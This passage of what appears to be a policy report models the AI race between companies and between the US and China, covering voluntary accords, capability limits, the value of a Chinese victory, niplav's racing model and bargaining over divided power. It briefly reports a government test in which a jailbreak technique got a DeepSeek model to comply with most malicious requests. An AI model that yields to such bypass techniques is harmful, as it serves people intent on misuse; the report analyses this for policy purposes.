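These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on how many companies there are. If each new company adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. Each new company here brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues share a fixed pool of resources.

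### One company holds back

Suppose only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is only 27% of the reduction all three would achieve by adopting it.

How rivals react to a smaller concession depends on how much losing is worth. When one company drops back, each rival's chance of winning rises from one in three toward one in two, where a head start shifts the odds most, so each has more reason to speed up. But each also has more reason to be careful, because a company that is more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. With three companies, the rivals slow down if losing is worth less than a quarter of winning and speed up if it is worth more. In Gan's baseline, it is worth exactly a quarter. A better consolation prize therefore slows the whole race but can make rivals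 less willing to slow down when one company does.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In Gan's model, a six-week delay by one company lowers its chance of winning from 33% to 31% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 74%. These effects roughly cancel for the company, because it was already moving at the speed that suited it best. A short delay therefore leaves the company little worse off, but it also does little to reduce the risk unless others join in. If all three companies delayed by six weeks, the risk would fall to 72%.

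### Watching rivals and publishing findings

In Gan's model, the three companies would not keep a promise to hold to the common rule's speed. Each could gain by going faster, and its rivals couldn't respond because each company sets its research share once for the whole takeoff period.

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other, and at moderate levels of risk the threat of a renewed race is enough to keep both slow. But Fudenberg and Koh find that one firm can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts if firms can hide a new model until they deploy it and the delay is too long. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to prevent this.

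In this model, a less threatening rival makes secrecy more dangerous. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, the discount rate is 3 and the disaster rate is 0.9. If the harm from a rival's progress falls from 1 to 0.5, the longest delay at which the firms still hold back shrinks by about a third, because the threat of a renewed race is a weaker deterrent. Gan's companies don't rely on threats, so for them a milder defeat always lowers the risk.

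Publishing the research itself would go further than revealing how capable a model is. If every company in Gan's model published its capability findings at once, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would end. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each company's work would bring everyone's arrival forward and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each would then strike the same balance between the two as a common rule, and total research would fall to the same 0.06%.

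Real publication would fall short of this. A delayed release gives its author a head start, companies can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read published findings. The result also assumes that companies publish, but a company that expects to win has a reason to withhold its findings.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that these steps are voluntary, though the text allows for turning them into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding",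 while Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord sets no penalties and doesn't mention speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. It could still make the race safer. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would respond by increasing their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%.

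A reduction of 21 percentage points is still slightly larger than the reduction a single company achieves by almost stopping its capability research. But nothing in the accord requires a fivefold increase in safety research. Audits might instead make the existing research more productive, but in Gan's calculations the companies then speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

### Agreed limits on capability

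Two months later, OpenAI proposed something closer to a common rule. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

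The argument for shared rules matches Gan's result that slowing down doesn't lower a company's odds when every company does it together. The proposed limits would work a little differently. As Kaplan (2026) describes them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would wait at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI reached a milestone, and the first to get there could move ahead. This is an improvement because it would reward safety research, but it would also reward declaring success early, so the lack of an independent checker is a serious gap.

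The other problem is what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of writing. Publishing its scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate, but he had three objections to using perplexity as a limit.

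Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it with rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but scored lower on overall ability, 137 against 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that companies could worsen their perplexity scores on purpose with almost no downside, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment.

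In Gan's terms, such a limit would restrain one kind of research, and companies would move their computing power to the other kind, where it could still win them the prize. Kaplan suggests also tracking how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These extra measures would leave companies fewer ways around the limit, but someone would also have to check each measure.

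A law could bind companies that would not keep a voluntary promise, and it would avoid the antitrust problems that may arise when competitors agree to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing includes a legislated speed limit among its principles. The limit is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human involvement. But an American law would bind only companies within its reach, and Gan's model does not include foreign competitors. Stretching the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 would give a rival outside the law more than four extra years to catch up.

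## The argument that China must not get there first

The rival that American law can't bind is usually China. Many American officials and AI executives think that stopping China from building advanced AI first justifies risks they would otherwise reject. Whether they are right depends largely on $l$, the value of a Chinese victory.

### The case for an American lead

The fullest version of the argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since better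 sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

Aschenbrenner also expects the loser's position to be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse orders. A ruler with obedient robots, and AI that could detect disloyalty, would have little to fear from coups or revolts. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants free countries to win because they can discover and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship could not do.

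He also thinks a large lead would make AI safer. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no time to spare, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to work on safety. He expects treaties to fail because a country that broke one could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, racing raises the chance of being first and lowers the takeover risk, so the United States should race as long as its own victory is better than China's and the expected outcome of holding back is better than a takeover. But the United States will not gain a large lead if China speeds up too. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that racing has to leave America better off than its other options would, not merely better off than China, and that a race could provoke sabotage or a pre-emptive strike.

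Dario Amodei proposed something similar in 2024 under the name "entente". As Transformer describes it, a coalition of allied countries would build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals the necessary chips. Authoritarian states could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a far stronger military. This offer might make losing tolerable for the Chinese people, but their rulers would have to give up power to accept it. Second place could still be worth almost nothing to the Communist Party, which would give it a strong reason to race.

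Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI could do the surveillance and punishment for which repressive governments have so far needed many people. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, to selected partners. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. The company wants tighter chip controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But if the contest continues indefinitely, a country that falls behind can recover, and coming second is less damaging than Aschenbrenner fears.

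Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and that in August 2026 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to "slow geopolitical rivals".

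Some officials use the same language about a different, commercial contest. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that America wins if the world "runs on the American technology stack". Coming second in that contest means selling fewer chips and models. A government might reasonably subsidise its companies to avoid this, but lost sales would be a poor reason to accept a higher risk of AI takeover.

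### What a Chinese victory is worth, and to whom

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy has long assumed that China would gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first. Aschenbrenner is more specific about the advantages but doesn't settle how bad they would be for America. He writes that "we risk it all" if America loses, which suggests a value near zero, but then allows that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone. Suppose that outcome is worth 0.9 and conquest is worth nothing. If each is equally likely, a Chinese victory is worth 0.45, just above the value at which racing stops being the better choice in this report's first table. If China is only 30% likely to show restraint, its victory is worth 0.27, and America should race.

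Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that an AI lead would turn into dominance so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputes Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly by improving communication, transport and logistics. China is also slow to adopt some technologies that its companies are good at making. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American businesses, although Alibaba is one of the world's large cloud providers.

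If an advantage in AI takes ten years to become a military one, the country in second place has ten years to catch up. This argument is weaker if AI can speed up its own adoption. As evidence against that, Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The cleanup took significant time, but the experiment is weak evidence of how long superintelligence would take to change an army.

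The value of a Chinese victory also depends on who is judging it. The American government might lose its global influence or even its independence, so it could value a Chinese victory at zero even if most people's lives went on much as before. American citizens have reason to care about their government's independence, but also about their own safety, income and freedom, which could survive a loss of influence. Humanity as a whole would be comparing two possible leaders of the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a Chinese victory were worth 0 to them and 0.8 to everyone else, its average value would be about 0.77.

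Aschenbrenner would reply that a Chinese dictatorship could dominate everyone, so people elsewhere shouldn't expect 0.8 either. Ding thinks Anthropic infers too much when it goes from Chinese parity in AI to worldwide repression. Many people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he sees the same mistake in the belief that Chinese technology will spread dictatorship. His objection is stronger if China merely sells AI to other countries than if it can impose its will on them.

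### How good a future under the party could be

A permanent Chinese lead might produce a better world than the Communist Party's record suggests. The party censors speech and imprisons dissidents partly because it fears losing power. If superintelligent AI made rebellion impossible, the party would have less reason to police what people said. AI might also plan the economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. So someone who cares only about average welfare could expect most people to live fairly well.

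There are good reasons to doubt this. Authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed their control even when they were secure, and freedom to speak is worth less to people who can't change anything by speaking. The party's treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans shows what it can do to people whose culture it regards as a threat. Anyone who values rights or cultural diversity for their own sake would reject the argument, which a strict utilitarian might make, that such persecution matters little because it would affect only a small share of the trillions of people who may live in the future.

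Moral progress matters more if the future is very long. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. Open societies seem better at making this kind of progress because people can criticise the prevailing view. A writer in *China Derangement Syndrome* fears that an AI-enabled surveillance state could lock in current Chinese ideology and prevent further improvement. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is a liberal democracy, which suggests that the problem is the Communist Party's system of government and not Chinese culture.

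How far this lowers $l$ depends on how likely America is to do better. Suppose a merely good future is only a tenth as valuable as an excellent one, and a Chinese-led world would always be merely good. If an American-led world had a one-in-five chance of being excellent and were otherwise merely good, a Chinese victory would be worth 0.36 of an American one. If America's chance were one in fifty, the figure would be 0.85. A person with a low opinion of the Chinese government can therefore still see little difference in value between the two victories, if they also expect little of the American government.

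Several critics expect little of the US government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators in the United States. A contributor to *About the US vs. China argument* observes that China has been less willing than the United States to go to war, but asks whether the reason is culture or merely weakness. If it is weakness, China's past restraint is a poor guide to what it would do with superintelligence.

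### Would China be more likely to lose control?

Chinese developers might also be more likely to lose control of their AI, which would make a Chinese victory worse. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. But the DeepSeek test measured resistance to misuse, and a model that refuses to help criminals might still pursue goals of its own.

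China's political system could raise or lower the risk. The Communist Party tolerates no rivals, so it has a strong motive to stop an AI system that might become one, and it can order companies to shut down without waiting for a court or legislature. But it has to learn about the danger in time. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl, and censorship makes it harder for employees or journalists to warn the public. More people can raise the alarm in America, though its government may be slower to act.

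If much of the harm comes from extra takeover risk, America can reduce that harm without changing how China is governed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing solutions to AI alignment, citing the Cold War precedent of the United States telling the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed both countries. Sharing alignment solutions would raise the value of second place even if America's opinion of the Communist Party stayed the same.

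### A model that comes out in favour of racing

The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) assigned numbers to all these outcomes in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. The post uses a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. It sets extinction at 0 and a safe victory by an unhurried international AI project at 1. The table shows the average inputs.

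| Who builds advanced AI first | Value if control holds | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
| China, with America not racing | 0.85 | 15% | 0.72 |
| An international project | 1.00 | 2% | 0.98 |

niplav rates a Chinese victory surprisingly highly. After a race, it is worth 84% as much as an American one. The post argues that most of the value of the future lies in how people eventually settle space, and that all governments would probably handle this badly. It also estimates a 35% chance that whoever controlled American AI would ignore the public and seize power. These are judgements about the good of humanity over a very long time, and an American official would have no reason to share them.

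The United States wins the race about 53% of the time, which makes racing worth 0.754 on average, compared with 0.722 for leaving advanced AI to China. This difference of 0.032 is the main result from niplav, who had expected the opposite.

Campaigning for an international project can do better than either. If the campaign fails, China builds the AI without a race, as in the third row of the table. A 10% chance of success gives an expected value of 0.748, slightly below that of racing, and a 20% chance gives 0.774. niplav concludes that advocacy is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 20%. But niplav tested only those two figures, and with the same inputs the break-even point is about 13%. The difference matters because one of the characters in niplav's post finds 10% plausible and 20% too high to believe.

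The requirement would disappear if America could keep racing while it negotiated. A failed negotiation would then leave America with 0.754 instead of 0.722, and any chance of success would justify the attempt. This assumes racing doesn't make an agreement harder to reach.

### Which assumptions produce the result

The next table changes the value of a Chinese victory and keeps niplav's other inputs. As in the original, a Chinese victory is worth 0.05 more without a race than with one.

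| Chinese victory after a race / without one | Racing | Not racing | Chance of an international project needed to beat racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.81 | any |
| 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 13% |
| 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 36% |
| −0.05 / 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 45% |
| −0.55 / −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.42 | 48% |

Not racing is the better choice only if a Chinese victory without a race is worth at least 0.92, almost as much as an American one. But even someone who thinks Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction should prefer a coin toss between the international project and a Chinese victory to a race. A government that also disliked sharing power might value a safe international project at 0.5 and a Chinese victory without a race at 0. It would then prefer the project to a race only if the project had at least an 89% chance of success.

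Racing does so well in this model partly because it doesn't raise the average risk of catastrophe, which is 14.7% with a race and 15% without one. A race makes each country more reckless, but it also gives the United States, which niplav considers the safer developer, a chance to win. The extra takeover risk in the expected-value rule is therefore slightly negative, and racing has almost no downside to weigh against the extra chance of coming first.

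For the same reason, the value assigned to an AI takeover hardly matters here. The post sets it at 0, and raising it to 0.3 would add 0.044 to the value of racing and 0.045 to the value of not racing. It starts to matter when racing carries a higher risk of takeover than not racing. If an unhurried China ran a 10% risk instead of 15%, not racing would be worth 0.765, more than racing. Racing would be slightly better again, at 0.799 against 0.795, if a takeover left people something worth 0.3. If a takeover were worth −1, not racing would be clearly better.

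niplav chose the risks in the post to suit a typical reader and personally considers AI much more dangerous, with a risk of about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and 45% without a race. Applying those figures to both countries makes racing worth 0.35 and not racing 0.47. So the author's own beliefs about risk reverse the result in the title.

In the model, an American victory in a race is worth 0.215 more than a Chinese one once the chance of catastrophe is included. Between 37% and 44% of this first-mover gap comes from China's higher risk, depending on which difference one removes first, and the rest comes from worse rule. Some people who want America to stay ahead divide the harm in about the same way, attributing two fifths to takeover risk and three fifths to a worse future. If shared safety research cut China's risk by ten percentage points, with or without a race, racing would be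 worth 0.79 and not racing 0.81.

The analysis also leaves out war. An extra 4% chance that racing would lead to a war as bad as extinction would cancel racing's advantage. The model also includes no penalty for delay, which favors the international project, since niplav expects it to take about 20 years longer than an American race. If each year of delay subtracted 0.01 from an outcome's value, and China without a race took four years longer, the chance of success needed to justify campaigning for the project would rise from 13% to 74%. Someone who expects advanced AI to save many lives could therefore accept niplav's other inputs and still reject the international project.

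### How the inputs have aged

niplav's forecast put the median date for American AI that would transform the world at about 2037, following a 2024 update of a well-known estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Anthropic now expects such systems by 2028. In the model, dates matter only because they determine who comes first, so an earlier date for both countries wouldn't change the result by itself. The size of the lead compared with the uncertainty matters much more.

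niplav assumed that China was a year behind. But the model draws the two countries' dates separately from forecasts that range over decades, so a one-year lead hardly affects who wins. If China instead reached the goal one year after the United States, give or take a year, America would win 84% of races. Racing would then be worth 0.82, and an international project would need a 38% chance of success to compete. Lawfare makes the corresponding point about close races. When two countries are roughly level, each has to take the possibility of losing seriously, and agreeing to cancel the race becomes more attractive.

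Recent evidence on the lead is mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's. But in August 2026, Bloomberg described the American lead as "rapidly narrowing" in a headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2026). The gap between models can shrink even as the gap in chips widens, because Chinese labs can learn from American models and use their own chips more efficiently. A lead of one year is still a defensible guess, but a few months would also fit the evidence.

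### Tyranny or takeover

A Chinese victory could be worse than an AI takeover if it led to permanent tyranny. This ranking resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and the best argument for it is that permanent tyranny could cause more suffering than extinction. A government that nobody could overthrow might torture its enemies for as long as it liked. It might also create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them cruelly.

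The best counterargument is that most people under dictatorships today work, raise families, see their friends and want to go on living. niplav would not give up 10% of a lifetime to avoid living under a government like China's, which implies that niplav values such a life at least 90% as much as a free one. Survivors would also have some chance of a kinder ruler later, even if AI enforcement made that chance slim. Extinction would eliminate that chance and end billions of lives that people value.

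The second argument seems stronger for authoritarian rule of the kind China has today. Anyone who ranks a Chinese victory below extinction has to predict cruelty on a far greater scale. But even a small chance of such cruelty can lower the expected value. If a Chinese victory has a 90% chance of being worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, its expected value is only 0.22. niplav's bell-shaped distributions give such extreme futures almost no weight. A fair comparison would also include the chance of comparable cruelty under an American dictator, or under AI systems that kept people alive.

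Ranking tyranny below takeover doesn't by itself make extra takeover risk attractive. For that, $v_H$, the value of holding back if control holds, has to fall below $t$, which means

$$l < \frac{t-q_H}{1-q_H}.$$

If America would still come first 30% of the time after holding back, and a takeover is worth 0, the condition holds only if a Chinese victory is worth less than −0.43. If it were worth −0.2, it would be worse than a takeover, but America would still be worse off accepting more takeover risk for its own sake, because it has a fair chance of winning safely. If holding back means certain defeat, as it does in niplav's model, $q_H$ is 0 and the condition becomes $l<t$.

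People who equate caution with surrender can therefore accept almost any danger. Suppose racing gives America an even chance of being first, while not racing guarantees a Chinese victory with a 15% takeover risk. If an American victory is worth 1, a Chinese victory 0.8 and a takeover 0, America should race only if the takeover risk from racing is below 24%. The limit rises to 43% if a Chinese victory is worth 0.5, and to 72% if it is worth 0.2. If a Chinese victory is worth nothing, America should race at any takeover risk below 100%.

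### Whether China is racing

China wants to lead in AI, and its armed forces are buying it. Anthropic describes the military using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that China is competing for economic and military advantage, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else.

The Chinese government's published plans suggest that it has priorities other than AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do talk about building AGI, but Chinese companies have had far less money to spend on it than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion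 from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

American claims to the contrary have sometimes rested on little evidence. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Why were we wrong about China and AI* found only a handful of references to AGI in the congressional commission's 793-page report from 2024, all in passages that urge the United States to race.

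*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote, so their judgements aren't independent. Public documents couldn't rule out a secret programme, but a serious state effort would need enormous computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise it.

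That evidence is a little old. In June 2026, according to PulseAugur's *China*, a page that collects news reports, China was planning to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The network could support a race to superintelligence or the wider use of ordinary AI, so the plan is better evidence of growing capacity than of intent. Meanwhile, apparently to encourage Chinese chipmakers, the Chinese government has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which the US had agreed to let China buy. It would probably have accepted them if it thought it was two years from permanent defeat.

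American talk of a race could start one even if there isn't one now. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan's opening line says that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting at the conference that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

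If China isn't racing, niplav's comparison undervalues slowing down, because it assumes that America always loses unless it races. If America slowed down and still came first at least 24% of the time, with the same value and 10% risk as in a race, slowing down would be better than racing. America has about ten times China's computing power, so it might well win that often, though this would be harder if its lead in models keeps shrinking.

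## An agreed division of power between rivals

Rivals could agree to share the gains from advanced AI instead of racing to build it first. Each would give up its chance of getting everything in return for a guaranteed share, and both could then develop AI more slowly. Political scientists have long studied a similar choice between war and settlement. War destroys things that both sides want, so both could usually do better by settling beforehand.

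### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the idea with two people bargaining over \$100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays \$20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth \$30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives each more than \$30, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If side A would win a fight with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the prize, the range for A's share runs from $p-c_A$ to $p+c_B$.

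In an AI race, the main cost of fighting is extra takeover risk. Suppose that this risk is 0.3 if two rivals race and 0.1 if they agree, that second place is worth 0.2, and that a takeover is worth nothing. A side whose chance of being first is $q$ should accept any share above

$$s_{\min} = \frac{0.7\,[\,q+0.2(1-q)\,]}{0.9}.$$

Two evenly matched rivals each need 0.467 of the total to accept a deal. A leader with an 80% chance of being first needs 0.653, and its rival needs 0.28. In both cases the shares add up to 0.933, so a deal is possible, with 0.067 of the total left to bargain over. This surplus exists because an agreement avoids some of the risk of racing. If racing were no more dangerous than an agreement, evenly matched rivals would each need 0.6, and no division could satisfy both.

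The table shows how the other outcomes affect the range for even rivals.

| Second place | AI takeover | Share each side needs | Sum of the two shares | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.778 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.933 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.544 | 1.089 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 1.067 | no |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.244 | 0.489 | yes |

If second place is worth 0.2, the range would disappear once a takeover left each side with more than 0.15, because racing would no longer be frightening enough.

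A better second place also makes a deal harder, which is more surprising because it usually favours restraint. Under the formula, a loser gets 0.2 for living in a world its rival controls, but a side gets nothing for its rival's part of a divided world. If a side benefits from that part too, a share $s$ is worth $s+0.2(1-s)$. Evenly matched rivals then need only a third each, and a better second place widens the range of divisions both would accept. This version fits if second place is worth something because the winner would sell its medicines abroad, as it presumably still would after a deal. The original version fits better if the benefit comes from one clear winner ending the danger of war.

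The two sides also have to agree roughly on who is ahead. In the first example, a side that thinks it has more than about a 55% chance of being first will refuse an even split, and both sides may think so at once. They could compare evidence, but Fearon points out that states have reasons to bluff and that proving one's strength can reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia underrated Japan's army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its quality, and Japan would have made its plan for winning less likely to work by explaining it. Similarly, an AI developer might have to reveal how an unreleased model works to prove how good it is.

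### Half of everything, or an even chance of all of it

If racing adds no risk and second place is worth nothing, an agreement to divide power may offer no advantage over racing. Suppose the value of power to each side is proportional to its share. If each side's share equals its chance of winning, the split is worth exactly as much as the race. For example, a guaranteed 80% share and an 80% chance of everything are both worth 0.8, where having all the power is worth 1.

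An even split is better than an even chance of everything for actors with diminishing returns, who care less about each extra unit the more they already have. If the value of a share is its square root, half of everything is worth 0.71, while the even chance is worth 0.5. Each side would accept any share above a quarter rather than take that chance.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which returns diminish faster. The United States and China have even odds of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A guaranteed 100 units is then as good as the gamble, but an even split would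 give each country 5,000. Both would prefer that split to racing unless one had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

This benefit shrinks as the loser keeps more. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be as good as a guaranteed 1,000 units. Each side would then be more willing to gamble, though it would still prefer the even split.

Fearon thinks most leaders dislike gambling when they could lose a war, because they want to keep the territory and power they have. He mentions Hitler as a possible exception. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich could probably get this from a small part of what advanced AI might produce. But a government that wants to dominate its rival gets little from an equal split. If both sides value a share at its square, half is worth 0.25, and each side would demand 71% to give up an even chance of everything.

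Companies and individuals vary too. A founder whose whole fortune is in one AI company might prefer a guaranteed half of the prize. An investor with stakes in several competitors has already spread the risk and may not mind if each of them gambles. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible might think twice as many stars could support twice as many lives, and so see no diminishing returns.

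Such people could profit by insuring more cautious ones. In another example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, while Bob cares about the order of magnitude. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they are rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they are poor. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob is also better off because he has 18 units in the bad case instead of 10.

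Even rivals that would refuse any split can gain from a bargain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that because fighting is costly, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war even if they like risk or can't divide the prize. For instance, they could draw lots, as Fearon mentions Mafia families did to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them. Two governments that each wanted all or nothing could draw lots for the right to develop AI slowly and alone. If the risks are the same as before and second place is worth nothing, the draw would be worth 0.45 to each, compared with 0.35 for racing. But the loser of the draw would have a strong incentive to start racing.

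### Speeding up before the talks

Forethought argues that rivals should make a deal as early as possible. In its example, after setting aside the minimum that each side would accept, 98% of the resources are left to bargain over when the odds are even, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance. The odds could also become more even, but on average this surplus shrinks as the sides learn more. The leading side may still want to wait, since its leverage will probably grow. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer better terms for signing now, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy.

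The prospect of talks can speed up the race, though, if each side's share will depend on its strength at the time of the talks. Suppose two even rivals expect to negotiate in a year, and the takeover risk is 10%. If only one side speeds up before the talks, it will get a share of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Each side that speeds up adds 5 percentage points to the risk. The table shows one side's expected value.

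| | Shares follow strength | Shares fixed at half |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| It speeds up, the rival doesn't | 0.51 | 0.425 |
| The rival speeds up, it doesn't | 0.34 | 0.425 |
| Both speed up | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When shares follow strength, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides speed up and end up with the same even split they would have had anyway, at twice the risk. Even with diminishing returns, where each side values its share at the square root of its size, each does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does. The sides can solve the problem by fixing the shares in advance. They could also base the shares on their strength at some past date, since neither can change that now. But a side that has pulled far ahead since then would probably refuse.

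When a temporary agreement expires, the rivals have to settle the division of power again. Forethought considers a deal that would cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, partly because governments may hesitate to sign away a future they don't understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly allowed for a review after 30 years. But as a temporary deal neared its end, each side might race to strengthen its position, and the deal could unravel.

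In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States get ahead first and bargain afterwards. He writes that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence. If China's leaders believe the same about Chinese leadership, the hope of an eventual agreement gives both countries another reason to race.

### Why the stronger side might break the deal

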